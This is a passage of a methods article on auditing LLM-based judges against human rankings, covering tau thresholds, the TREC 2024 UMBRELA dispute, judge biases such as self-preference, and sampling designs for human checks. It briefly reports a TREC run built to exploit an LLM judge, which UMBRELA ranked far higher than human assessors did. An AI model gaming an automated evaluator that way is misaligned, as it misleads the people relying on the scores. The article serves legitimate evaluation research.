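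Any fixed pass mark for tau is therefore doubtful. Search researchers often use 0.9, which comes from comparisons between human assessors. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) proposes it as a minimum for LLM labels because Voorhees found a tau of 0.896 between the official judgments and an independent set for a TREC task. In her better-known study of 48 topics, tau ranged from 0.841 to 0.996.

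Agreement between people also depends on the score used to rank the search systems. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), which describes another search evaluation, compares system rankings under 5,000 random pairs of possible judgment sets. The average tau was 0.926 when the score covered the top 100 results, but 0.739 for reciprocal rank, which depends only on the position of the first relevant result. Most human assessors would miss a pass mark of 0.9 on that score. Agreement between LLM and human labels also depends on the score. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that earlier LLM labels for Portuguese collections reproduced the human system ranking on nDCG but not on the share of relevant results in the top ten.

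### The TREC 2024 dispute

These problems were central to a dispute over whether LLMs can replace human assessors at TREC. In 2024, TREC ran a track on retrieval-augmented generation, where a system finds passages that a chatbot can use in its answer. Participants submitted ranked lists of passages, known as runs, for 301 queries. Upadhyay and colleagues compared the system rankings from fully human judgments with those from UMBRELA, an open tool that uses an LLM to grade each passage's relevance.

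The two rankings had a tau of 0.89. Upadhyay and colleagues also tried two mixed procedures, one in which UMBRELA filtered the passages before people judged them and one in which people revised its grades. LLM assistance did not seem to bring the rankings any closer to the fully human one, and they concluded that automatic judgments could replace human ones for measuring how well systems perform overall.

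Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, rejected that conclusion. They recalculated tau after leaving out the weakest runs:

| Runs included | Tau | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | about 6% |
| Top 60 | 0.84 to 0.85 | 8% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

Pairs among the top 20 runs make up only 7% of all pairs but about 30% of the reversed ones. UMBRELA's top run ranked fifth under human judgments, and the top run under human judgments ranked sixth under UMBRELA. Another run, which its team had built to exploit an LLM judge, ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human judgments.

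Researchers who use TREC data to show that a new system beats the best existing ones need the top of the ranking to be right. A tau of 0.89 across all 75 runs is weak evidence that UMBRELA can settle such comparisons. But the tau of 0.51 for the top 20 runs is uncertain too. People judged only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that, without error bars, noise could explain some of the differences. They also chose the top 20 by human scores, and runs in such a group score close together, so a second team of human assessors would probably reproduce their order less well than the order of all 75. A second set of human judgments for the same 20 runs would show how much of the drop from 0.89 to 0.51 is due to UMBRELA.

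Another objection would apply even if tau were 1 for today's systems. Soboroff (2025), who also co-authored the study by Upadhyay and colleagues, argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that using an LLM to write the reference labels limits how high a system can score. A search system that recognises relevant passages better than the LLM does will lose points wherever the two disagree.

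### Top systems and significance tests

Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024) compared LLM and human judgments using top-weighted correlations, which are better suited to measuring agreement at the top of the ranking. They concluded that LLM judgments rank the best systems unfairly.

They also checked whether differences between systems were *statistically significant*, meaning larger than chance variation between queries would usually produce. A false positive here is a pair of systems that differ significantly under the LLM judgments but not under the human ones. Otero and colleagues call the rate of false positives "exceedingly high".

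Some of these "false" positives may be real differences that the human judgments missed. The number of queries also matters, because even tiny differences become statistically significant with enough queries, and LLM labels are cheap enough to cover far more queries than people can judge. A fair test therefore uses the same queries for the LLM and the people.

In *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling*, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2026) had nine models label passages from the 2021 and 2022 TREC Deep Learning tracks, then used the labels to rank all the submitted runs. Tau between the model-based and human rankings ranged from 0.78 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 2022 data to 0.94 for GPT-4o on the 2021 data.

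Most of the models missed significant differences found with human judgments more often than they added new ones, the opposite of the pattern that Otero and colleagues describe. This seems to be because the models labelled more passages relevant than people did, which helped weak systems most and narrowed the gaps between scores. GPT-4o was the exception, exaggerating the gaps and producing more false positives than misses. Human and model judgments gave significant results in opposite directions in only nine of roughly 62,000 comparisons, and seven of those nine came from the small LLaMA 3 8B.

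The two studies' results differ, so the kind of error to expect probably depends on the model and the data. The results of Alaofi and colleagues give some reason to trust a clear winner found with an LLM judge, at least for ordinary search systems. A finding of "no significant difference" is less informative, because a lenient judge can hide a real improvement.

The errors also followed a pattern that a high tau did not reveal. The LLM labels raised the scores of keyword-based systems by almost twice as much as those of neural ones, possibly because the LLMs tended to label a passage relevant when it contained words from the query. Weaker systems generally gained more, and the keyword systems were mostly weak. When Alaofi and colleagues compared systems of similar quality, the gap shrank but remained for every LLM except GPT-4o. That comparison included only five neural systems, so it is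 far from conclusive.

The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better, but a newer model isn't automatically a better match. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) reports results very similar to GPT-4o's with DeepSeek V3 and slightly worse ones with LLaMA 3.3 70B. With chatbots, Han and Kim found in November 2026 that the large Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower tau with human voters than the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

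### Good verdicts and good rankings

An auditor with little human data might pick the judge with the best record on single comparisons, and Gera and colleagues tested whether that works. Their benchmark, JuStRank, covers 48 judges, including ten LLMs with four kinds of prompt each and eight reward models, which are trained to score answers. Each judge scored 63 systems' answers to 500 instructions, for about 1.5 million scores in total. Gera and colleagues turned the scores into system rankings and compared these with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena.

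The best judge, Qwen2.5 72B, reached a tau of 0.83, so about one pair in twelve was in the wrong order. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. Judges that did better on RewardBench, a test of single comparisons, were not always better at ranking systems. This comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the prompts differed and some reward models may be tuned to RewardBench.

The prompt mattered almost as much as the model. Asking the judge for a score from 0 to 100, or a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", generally worked better than asking it to compare each answer with a fixed opponent's.

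Two traits helped explain which judges ranked well. The first was *decisiveness*, a tendency to exaggerate the gap between strong and weak systems. When people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B typically preferred it more than 90% of the time. This exaggeration doesn't change the order of the systems, and more decisive judges tended to rank better (decisiveness had a correlation of 0.55 with tau).

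The other trait was bias towards particular systems. Gera and colleagues define a judge's bias towards system a as

B(a) = average over opponents b of [judge's win rate for a against b − human win rate for a against b]

The human win rates were first adjusted for each judge's decisiveness, so that exaggeration would not count as bias. The spread of the bias B across systems shows how unevenly a judge treats them. Judges with a larger spread tended to produce worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56). Most judges were too generous to the model Athene-70B and often ranked it first, while GPT-4-0613, which people ranked 27th, received a median rank of 38th from the judges.

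JuStRank compared its judges with people on Chatbot Arena who voted on different prompts, although Gera and colleagues chose the two sets of prompts to be similar. The figure of 0.83 is also the best result from many set-ups, so chance probably made it a little too high.

### How the choice of opponent changes tau

Comparing every pair of systems is expensive, so many leaderboards compare each system with a single fixed opponent, called an *anchor*. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 chatbots as anchors, using five judges and 750 prompts.

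The choice of anchor matters at least as much as the choice of judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau with the human ranking was 0.56 for the best anchor and 0.37 for the worst, a difference equivalent to about 22 of the 231 pairs changing order. With the other judges, the difference between the best and worst anchors ranged from 0.18 to 0.31. When all pairs were compared, switching from the worst judge to the best raised tau by 0.18.

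The best anchors were mid-ranked models. The strongest model, o3, was a poor anchor because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When two models both lose to o3, we can't tell from those results which of the two is better.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two chatbots with strengths of 0 and 0.5 win 44% and 56% of the time against an anchor with a strength of 0.25, but 1.8% and 2.9% of the time against an anchor with a strength of 4. Telling them apart with the stronger anchor takes about 11 times as many comparisons.

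Choosing a good anchor doesn't make up for a poor judge. Even when the judges compared all pairs, tau with the human ranking was only 0.33 to 0.51, far below the best results on JuStRank. One likely reason is that these 22 chatbots were closer in quality than JuStRank's 63 systems, which include many weak ones.

The best anchor also depends on which part of the ranking matters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a stronger anchor for comparing strong models. If the funder compared all its proposals with a single proposal to save money, it should pick one ranked near 40th rather than one from the middle of the list.

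### Matching the measure to the decision

*Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) recommends Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho when the whole order matters, AP correlation when the top matters most, and ordinary linear correlation when the aim is to predict the scores themselves. None of these measures is well suited to a decision with a sharp cutoff.

Suppose the model ranks the funder's 400 proposals exactly as the experts do, except that it reverses the order of those ranked 21st through 60th. Tau is 0.98 and AP correlation is 0.91, but the model's top 40 contains only 20 of the 40 proposals that the experts would fund. For this decision, the number of proposals that the two top-40 lists share is both the simplest measure and the best one. The top-40 lists of two unrelated rankings would share about four.

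| Decision | Measure |
|---|---|
| Tell every applicant their rank | Tau, or tau-b if there are ties |
| Fund a fixed number of proposals | Overlap between the two lists of winners |
| Show search results that people read from the top | RBO, with p set to how far they read, or AP correlation |
| Choose between a few leading systems | Agreement on the pairs among those systems only |
| Find items that are badly out of place | The largest differences in position, item by item |

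The funder can't calculate the overlap directly, because 300 comparisons are too few to produce a human top 40. It can instead measure how often the experts agree with the model on pairs that compare a funded proposal with a rejected one. Only about 54 of 300 random pairs would do so, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points at 70% agreement. If the funder chose all 300 pairs from across the cutoff, the margin would be about 5 points.

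## Telling systematic disagreement from noise

A model's ranking can differ from the human one because the model has a consistent bias, or because its judgments and the human ones are both noisy. The correlation between the two rankings is often not enough to tell which. Han and Kim faced this problem in their November 2026 study, in which five models re-judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine chatbots.

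They preregistered their predictions and analysis before collecting the main verdicts. They predicted that the judges would often disagree with individual votes but still rank the chatbots much as people did, with a median tau above 0.8. The median was 0.67, and values ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Leaving Luna out raises the median to 0.78, still below the prediction.

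Han and Kim then compared each judge with a random-error model, a simulated judge with the same share of ties and rate of agreement with voters, but with disagreements scattered randomly over the battles. Every real judge's tau fell within the range containing 95% of its simulated taus. That includes Luna, which agreed with voters so little that random errors alone could have scrambled its ranking of nine chatbots. The tau values therefore don't establish whether Luna, at 0.17, or Haiku, at 0.89, is biased.

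### Preferences by provider

The leans became visible when Han and Kim grouped the chatbots by company. For each judge and company, the table shows the judge's win rate for that company's chatbots minus the voters' win rate, in percentage points. A tie counts as half a win.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
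| Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Each figure comes from at least 870 battles, so sampling variation would rarely exceed about four points. But some of these differences may come from guessing rather than favouritism. Voters ranked Anthropic's three chatbots last, so a judge that guessed would give them more wins than voters did, and fewer to the Google and OpenAI chatbots at the top. Part of Luna's row fits that pattern.

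A judge steadier than a single voter has the opposite effect, widening the gap between strong and weak chatbots. That may explain much of the results in the Haiku and Flash-Lite rows. Flash-Lite seems to favour its own provider, Google, by 15.5 points, but Haiku, an Anthropic model, also favours Google, by 12.6 points.

Neither effect explains the last two columns. Voters put the Alibaba and Mistral chatbots fifth and sixth, in the middle of the order, where guessing and steadiness should both have little effect. But all five judges rated them lower than voters did, Opus by 16 and 19 points. Opus and Sonnet also placed Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters placed it seventh. These differences are systematic, but they don't show whether the judges or the voters have better taste.

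### What agreement between two judges shows

When there are no human votes, people often check a judge's conclusion by repeating the comparison with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of chatbots where voters had a clear favourite. The judges Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked that favourite on 22 pairs and were wrong on the same one, so checking one judge against the other would not have caught the mistake.

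Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only seven. Requiring either of the other two judges to agree with Luna left eight conclusions, seven of them right, and no conclusion on the other 15 of the 23 pairs. A second judge can therefore expose a bad judge, but without human votes an auditor can't tell whether two judges who agree are both right.

All three of these judges disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the battles where each picked a winner. If their disagreements were independent, the figure would be 3.5%. Shared bias could explain the difference, but so could unusual votes, because every competent judge will disagree with a voter who picks the worse answer. Each battle has only one vote, so the data can't separate the two explanations. Unusual votes probably account for much of the difference, since the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion once the votes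 for each pair of chatbots were averaged.

Luna ran without reasoning, while Opus and Sonnet used low-effort reasoning, so Luna's poor result may reflect the setting as much as the model. Haiku also ran without reasoning and did well, so the setting alone doesn't make a judge perform poorly. The cause of Luna's result matters because the whole benefit of a second judge in this study came from filtering out Luna's errors. Han and Kim also planned a sixth judge but dropped it for logistical reasons after seeing some of the results. They tested only one prompt, in English, although 37% of the battles were in an identified language other than English.

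### Disagreement by rank gap

Random disagreement should be common between items of similar quality and rare between items that people rank far apart. An auditor can check this by plotting the rate of disagreement against the *rank gap*, the distance between two items in the human reference. The Bradley–Terry model gives the rates to expect from noise alone:

| Gap in strength | Perfect ranker against one expert | Judge as noisy as one expert |
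|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 39% |
| 2 | 12% | 21% |
| 3 | 5% | 9% |

The perfect ranker always picks the stronger item, so it disagrees with the expert only when the expert picks the weaker one. A 27% disagreement rate would be excellent at a gap of 1 but alarming at a gap of 3.

Brocai and Becker give a reason to concentrate on large gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that the stronger item wins equal the gap between the two items' scores. On that scale, a wrong verdict at a gap of 3 is 15 times as strong a sign of a bad judge as one at a gap of 0.2, but both lower an ordinary agreement rate by the same amount.

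That fits their simulation of judges with equal agreement rates, in which errors on pairs with large gaps harmed the ranking most, even when the judges got more of the close pairs right.

They found a similar pattern with real models. Six small models compared texts from two collections, school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and student essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order reversed, and Brocai and Becker recorded how often it picked the same text both times. They then correlated this consistency with how well the model's ranking matched the human one, across the 12 combinations of model and collection:

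| Pairs used to measure consistency | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Closest quarter | 0.25 |
| All pairs | 0.56 |
| Furthest quarter | 0.90 |

Only the 0.90 was statistically significant. The overall figure can also be misleading. On the reading passages, Gemma 3 4B usually chose whichever text came first, so it was consistent on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet Gemma's ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, almost the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69, because it got enough of the widely separated pairs right to recover most of the order.

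Twelve results from six models are too few to rule out a moderate link, so the 0.56 may reflect a real one. A judge can also be consistent without agreeing with people, since it can pick the wrong text both times.

More seriously, some decisions depend almost entirely on close pairs. Brocai and Becker accept that these pairs will matter more as judges improve and as leaderboards compare systems of nearly equal quality. Close pairs already determine who gets money at a funding cutoff. Suppose the strengths of the funder's 400 proposals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proposals in 30th and 50th place then differ by only about 0.29, and experts would choose the better one 57% of the time.

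If the model adds 0.3 to a proposal's strength because its prose is polished, that proposal can rise from 50th place to about 30th and win a grant. When two proposals differ in strength by 3, giving the weaker one the same bonus lowers the stronger one's chance of winning the comparison only from 95% to 94%. A plot of disagreements at large gaps in strength would therefore not reveal this bias.

The funder would also find this plot hard to make, because it has no human ranking from which to calculate the gaps. Earlier reviewers' scores could be a rough substitute, as long as they are separate from the comparisons under test. Even then, splitting 300 pairs into four groups of 75 leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on each group's rate, so the plot could reveal a badly broken judge but not a mild bias.

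### Which way the disagreements lean

Many disagreements on close pairs are evidence of bias if they go in the same direction, but a single one is almost no evidence. To look for bias, the auditor picks a feature that only some items have and compares items with and without it.

Suppose the funder uses its 300 comparisons on pairs that set an AI-assisted proposal against an unassisted one, and doesn't tell the experts which is which. The results are:

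| | Experts favour assisted | Experts favour unassisted |
|---|---|---|
| **Model favours assisted** | 120 | 66 |
| **Model favours unassisted** | 30 | 84 |

The model and the experts agree on 204 pairs, or 68%. On the other 96, the model alone favours the assisted proposal 66 times and the experts alone favour it 30 times. McNemar's test checks whether such a split is too uneven to be chance:

z = (66 − 30) / √(66 + 30) = 3.67

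If the model and the experts chose assisted proposals equally often in the long run, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 4,000 audits. The formula leaves out the 204 agreements because they add the same number of wins to both sides.

A 48–48 split would give the same 68% agreement but a z of 0, so the agreement rate alone can't distinguish a model that favours AI-assisted writing from one that doesn't.

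The auditor should also report the size of the difference. The model chose the assisted proposal in 62% of pairs and the experts in 50%, a difference of 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 18. With only 100 pairs and the same proportions, the disagreements would split 22 to 10 and z would be 2.1, close to the usual threshold of 1.96.

This interval treats the pairs as independent, but they aren't quite. The 300 pairs have 600 slots and there are only 400 proposals, so some proposals must appear in more than one pair. An unusual proposal can then produce several disagreements in the same direction. A bootstrap that resamples proposals instead of pairs accounts for this.

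An even split is the right benchmark here only because the experts chose each kind of proposal equally often. If they had instead chosen the assisted proposal in 180 of the 300 pairs, and the model had reversed 32% of their choices at random, only the model would have favoured the assisted proposal in about 38 pairs, and only the experts in about 58. That gives a z of −2.0, which looks like a bias against AI-assisted writing although the model has none. Random errors pull every group's win rate toward 50%, just as guessing would have raised the win rates of Anthropic's low-ranked chatbots in Han and Kim's data.

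The auditor can avoid much of this problem by pairing proposals of similar quality, such as those with similar scores from earlier reviewers. Otherwise, the auditor should compare the observed split with the one random errors would produce, which is 38 to 58 in this case.

### Separating length from authorship

Even a clear lean may have a different cause from the one the auditor had in mind. AI-assisted proposals may be longer, for example, and the model may just favour length. Suppose the funder's 300 pairs break down like this:

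| | Pairs | Model alone favours assisted | Experts alone favour assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted proposal is longer | 250 | 63 | 18 |
| Assisted proposal is shorter | 50 | 3 | 12 |

The totals are still 66 and 30, but the lean reverses to favour the unassisted proposal when the assisted one is shorter. In both rows the model chooses the longer proposal 18 percentage points more often than the experts do, so length accounts for the whole difference.

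A regression can separate the effects of several features at once. The auditor codes each pair as +1 if only the model favours the assisted proposal, −1 if only the experts do and 0 if they agree. The regression then estimates how much of this difference is associated with length, how much with topic and how much with AI assistance after accounting for the other two. Here the estimate for AI assistance is zero, but with a margin of error of about 8 points, because only 50 pairs help distinguish the effect of assistance from that of length. If every assisted proposal were longer than the one it was paired with, no regression could separate the two effects.

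Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used a regression on scores to measure whether models favour their own answers. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored one another's answers, and three trained people rated every answer too. In simplified form, the regression is

judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + error

where "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a related model wrote it. The constant can differ between judges, so a generous judge doesn't look biased, and β allows a judge to spread its scores more or less widely than people do. What remains in γ is the bonus that a judge gives its own answers over equally good answers from unrelated models. For example, with a constant of 0, a β of 0.8 and a γ of 0.25, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and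 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inflated the scores of their own answers, while Llama 3 8B lowered the scores of its own. Claude and GPT judges also favoured related models. The effects were small, but the best models also differed little, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o only about 0.02 apart, roughly the size of the bias.

The judges also gave longer answers higher scores, but so did the people, and the link with length almost disappeared once the regression included the human scores. An auditor who looked only at the judges' scores would have wrongly concluded that the judges had a length bias.

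Other data do show a length bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tests twelve model judges in several languages, and on most criteria, most of the judges chose the longer response more often than people did. The funder has to test on its own proposals whether a model ranker overrates length.

Noise in the human scores can also create apparent bias. If a judge's own answers are truly better than others by d, and the human scores have reliability r, the regression attributes only part of that advantage to quality. The rest, β(1 − r)d, appears as a bonus for the judge's own answers. With β = 1, r = 0.5 and d = 0.4, an unbiased judge appears to give its own answers 0.2 extra points.

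This error makes strong models look biased in their own favour and weak ones biased against themselves, which is broadly what Spiliopoulou and colleagues found. Two of their other results suggest that the error doesn't fully explain this pattern. Their estimates were similar when they replaced the human scores with average scores from other companies' models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of the weaker Claude v2.

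### Does a model favour its own writing?

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own text too highly. It matters particularly to the funder because some applicants may have drafted their proposals with the model that now ranks them.

Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026. Han and Kim write that most of the judges favoured their own responses and those of sibling models. The judges also agreed with one another much more than with the human voters. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter chose it only 60.6% of the time.

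A model that writes good answers should often prefer its own, so a high rate of voting for itself is weak evidence of bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, Claude Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the outside judges also ranked Opus first, and it gave itself almost no extra points (+0.02).

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that a common measure of how much judges favour their own model family had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the models that wrote the answers, so it was mostly measuring quality. They therefore compared different judges' ratings of the same model's answers, checking, for example, whether Llama rates Llama's answers higher than other judges do. All four open-weight families in the study still favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

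In Han and Kim's table, Flash-Lite favoured Google's chatbots by 15.5 points relative to voters. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku also favoured them, Luna did not, and these four judges averaged +4.6 points. The same comparison therefore leaves about 11 points that might come from Flash-Lite's preference for its own provider. Anthropic's chatbots had only two outside judges, and these differed from voters in opposite directions. Luna favoured them by 24.5 points, more than any Anthropic judge did, while Flash-Lite was 11 points below the voters.

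Some studies find little self-preference once they control for quality. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracts the human scores and the average effect of unrelated judges, and finds no measurable preference for any of three models' answers. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) finds that judges only slightly favour stories from their own model family.

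Even when the auditor knows which answer is right, a model that votes for its own wrong answer may be making a mistake rather than showing bias. A model that gets a difficult question wrong will probably also judge other answers to it poorly.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that votes for its own worse answers prefers them because they are its own or is only confused. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability that the judge voted for itself. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a similarly inferior one from another model and measured how often the judge voted for that. A judge that is only confused should vote for both inferior answers equally often, so only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference.

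Over 37,448 comparisons, the swap accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On a test of instruction-following, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers 39.1% of the vote, but this was only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. In the news-summary tests, two older GPT models favoured their own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior summaries.

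Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and larger models generally kept more of their measured bias. For open-ended tasks such as translation and summarising, the method uses other models to identify the worse answer, so a bias shared by those models could affect the result.

The funder could use a similar control if applicants say which AI tool they used. It would compare proposals drafted with the ranker's own model to proposals drafted with another company's model, matched on the experts' assessment of quality. If the ranker overrates both groups equally, it is biased toward AI-assisted writing in general, and switching to another company's ranker might not help much.

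### Testing many features

An auditor can test for bias by length, topic, institution, country, writing style and many other features, and some will look significant by chance. With 20 independent features and no real bias, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Holm's correction deals with this by making the threshold stricter. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there is no lean. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The funder's 66–30 split has a p-value of about 0.0002 and would pass even as one of 200 tests.

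Another approach is to search for leans in half of the pairs and test the most interesting one in the other half. In 150 pairs, the same proportions would give a split of 33 to 15 and a z of 2.6, which is good evidence for a single prediction made in advance.

Correcting for chance doesn't rule out other explanations. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the scores that ten models gave to their own texts and to others'. After Holm's correction, three models scored their own texts significantly higher and two scored them significantly lower. On average, Kimi K2.6 gave its own texts 1.09 points more, and Qwen3.6-35B gave its own 0.90 less. But these comparisons did not control for differences between the texts, and the apparent self-preference disappeared in the analysis that did.

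### The items that move furthest

These tests look only for patterns that the auditor has already thought of. Reading the items on which the two rankings differ most can reveal other problems, such as a document that the software garbled or a type of experiment that the model misinterprets.

Ding and colleagues compared a model's rankings of neutron-beam proposals at Oak Ridge with the reviewers' rankings. The Spearman correlation was around 0.6 for most rounds of applications, but it ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. When they left out the 10% of proposals with the largest differences in rank, it was at least 0.5 in every round. They suggest sending the excluded proposals to the review committee.

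The committee may well find serious errors that way, but the higher correlation is not evidence that it will. Removing the largest disagreements always raises a correlation, even when they are only noise. If you remove the 10% of items on which two unrelated rankings differ most, their correlation rises from zero to about 0.2. Ding and colleagues also used the reviewers' scores to break ties in the model's ranking, and vice versa, which makes the two rankings look slightly more alike.

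A large difference in rank may also come from the human reviewers. Each Oak Ridge proposal had at most three reviewers, so one harsh review could move it far down the ranking. Before blaming the model, the funder should have a new expert read the proposal without knowing either rank. If the new expert agrees with the first reviewers, the model probably made a mistake, and the funder should then check whether it made the same mistake on other proposals.

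van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, found causes of this kind by looking at one question at a time. Five models and human experts applied a checklist of 21 yes-or-no questions to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder. The models agreed with the experts almost perfectly on some questions and only about 10% of the time on one. Coin flips would agree about half the time, so 10% can't be random error. The question asked whether a paper included a plot for each statistical model it tested. The LLMs tended to answer yes if they found any plot, while the experts required all of them.

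Van der Kuil and colleagues reworded or split several ambiguous questions and removed four. Agreement rose for all five models. GPT-5 mini's Cohen's kappa, for example, rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on the same studies. Some of that gain must come from dropping difficult questions. Better agreement on the questions also didn't always produce a better ranking. GPT-5 mini's rank correlation with the experts' total scores fell from 0.63 to 0.41, but the other four models' correlations rose.

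Auditors should also check the top and bottom of the ranking, where errors can be large for reasons unrelated to the judge. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a project led at the University of Cambridge, compares human and AI marks for 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, differed most from the examiners on the best and worst essays. Every model gave several points less to essays the examiners had marked at 75, and several points more to essays they had marked at 50.

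OPRAISE attributes this to a bias toward middling marks, but a second human examiner would show some of the same pattern. An essay with a very high mark is often both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next examiner. If the average mark is 60 and two examiners' marks have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, essays that the first examiner marks at 75 will average 69 from the second.

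Noise also makes human marks more spread out. If examiners' reliability is 0.6, a model that gave every essay its true mark would spread its marks √0.6, or 0.77, times as widely as an examiner. The models' marks were 0.47 to 0.82 times as widely spread. A perfect marker would have a ratio of 0.47 only if the examiners' reliability were 0.22, so at least some of the models probably do compress the scale. To measure how much, an auditor can select the essays that one examiner marked highest and lowest, then compare the model's marks on them with those of a second examiner who marked them independently.

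Compression would not change the order of the essays. The correlation between the models' combined ranking and the examiners' was 0.65 at Cambridge, 0.50 at Nottingham and 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan, so something else must have affected the order. Random variation in the models is an unlikely cause, because they gave the same mark again 84 to 99% of the time. Noise in the examiners' marks surely contributed, but OPRAISE also found a systematic difference that could affect the order. The models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had more complex sentences or used a wider range of words, while the examiners' marks had almost no relation to any of these.

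## Choosing which items people should check

An auditor can use human checks to estimate how often the model's ranking is wrong, or to find and correct particular mistakes. An estimate requires checks spread over the whole ranking, but the auditor can find mistakes faster by checking where they are common.

Suppose the funder cares only about the 14,400 pairs that compare a funded proposal with a rejected one. It runs a second judge, from another company, on all of them. The two judges disagree on 20% of the pairs, and on those pairs the model ranker is wrong 40% of the time. ("Wrong" here means that an expert would pick the other proposal.) On the 80% of pairs where the judges agree, the ranker is wrong only 10% of the time. Its overall error rate is

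0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.16

The funder doesn't know any of these error rates, and it can have experts compare only 300 pairs. If it chooses only pairs where the judges disagree, the experts will find about 120 errors, compared with 48 in a random sample of all pairs. But the funder will then have no information about the pairs where the judges agree, which contain half of all the errors.

### Weighting the sample

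The funder could instead have the experts check 150 pairs from each group. The experts would find about 60 errors where the judges disagree and 15 where the judges agree. Dividing 75 errors by 300 pairs gives an error rate of 25%, above the true 16%, because the disputed pairs make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the ranking.

The solution is to give each checked pair a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. If pair i had a chance πᵢ of entering the sample, and eᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate over all N pairs is

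(1/N) × Σ eᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the checked pairs. There are 2,880 disputed pairs, so each of the 150 in the sample represents 19.2 pairs. Each of the 150 agreed pairs represents 76.8. The estimated number of errors is 60 × 19.2 + 15 × 76.8 = 2,304, which is 16% of 14,400.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) traces this *inverse-probability estimator* to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. A pair with a 1% chance of selection appears in one sample out of 100 and counts 100 times when it does, so on average it counts once. This works only if every pair has some chance of selection and the auditor knows that chance. If the auditor picks the 300 most suspicious pairs, the others have no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for their absence.

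The same idea works when experts score proposals individually. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends it to U-statistics, a class of averages over pairs or larger groups of items that includes Kendall's tau. A pair counts only if the experts score both of its proposals. If each proposal has a one in ten chance of selection, a pair has about a one in 100 chance of being counted and gets a weight of about 100.

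### How to divide the checks

Sampling separately from each group is called *stratified sampling*, and the groups are *strata*. The simplest version is proportional, so the funder would check 60 disputed pairs and 240 agreed ones. A plain random sample would contain roughly those numbers, but stratifying guarantees them.

*Neyman allocation* is the division that makes the estimate as precise as possible. It sets the number of checks in stratum h by

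n_h ∝ N_h × σ_h

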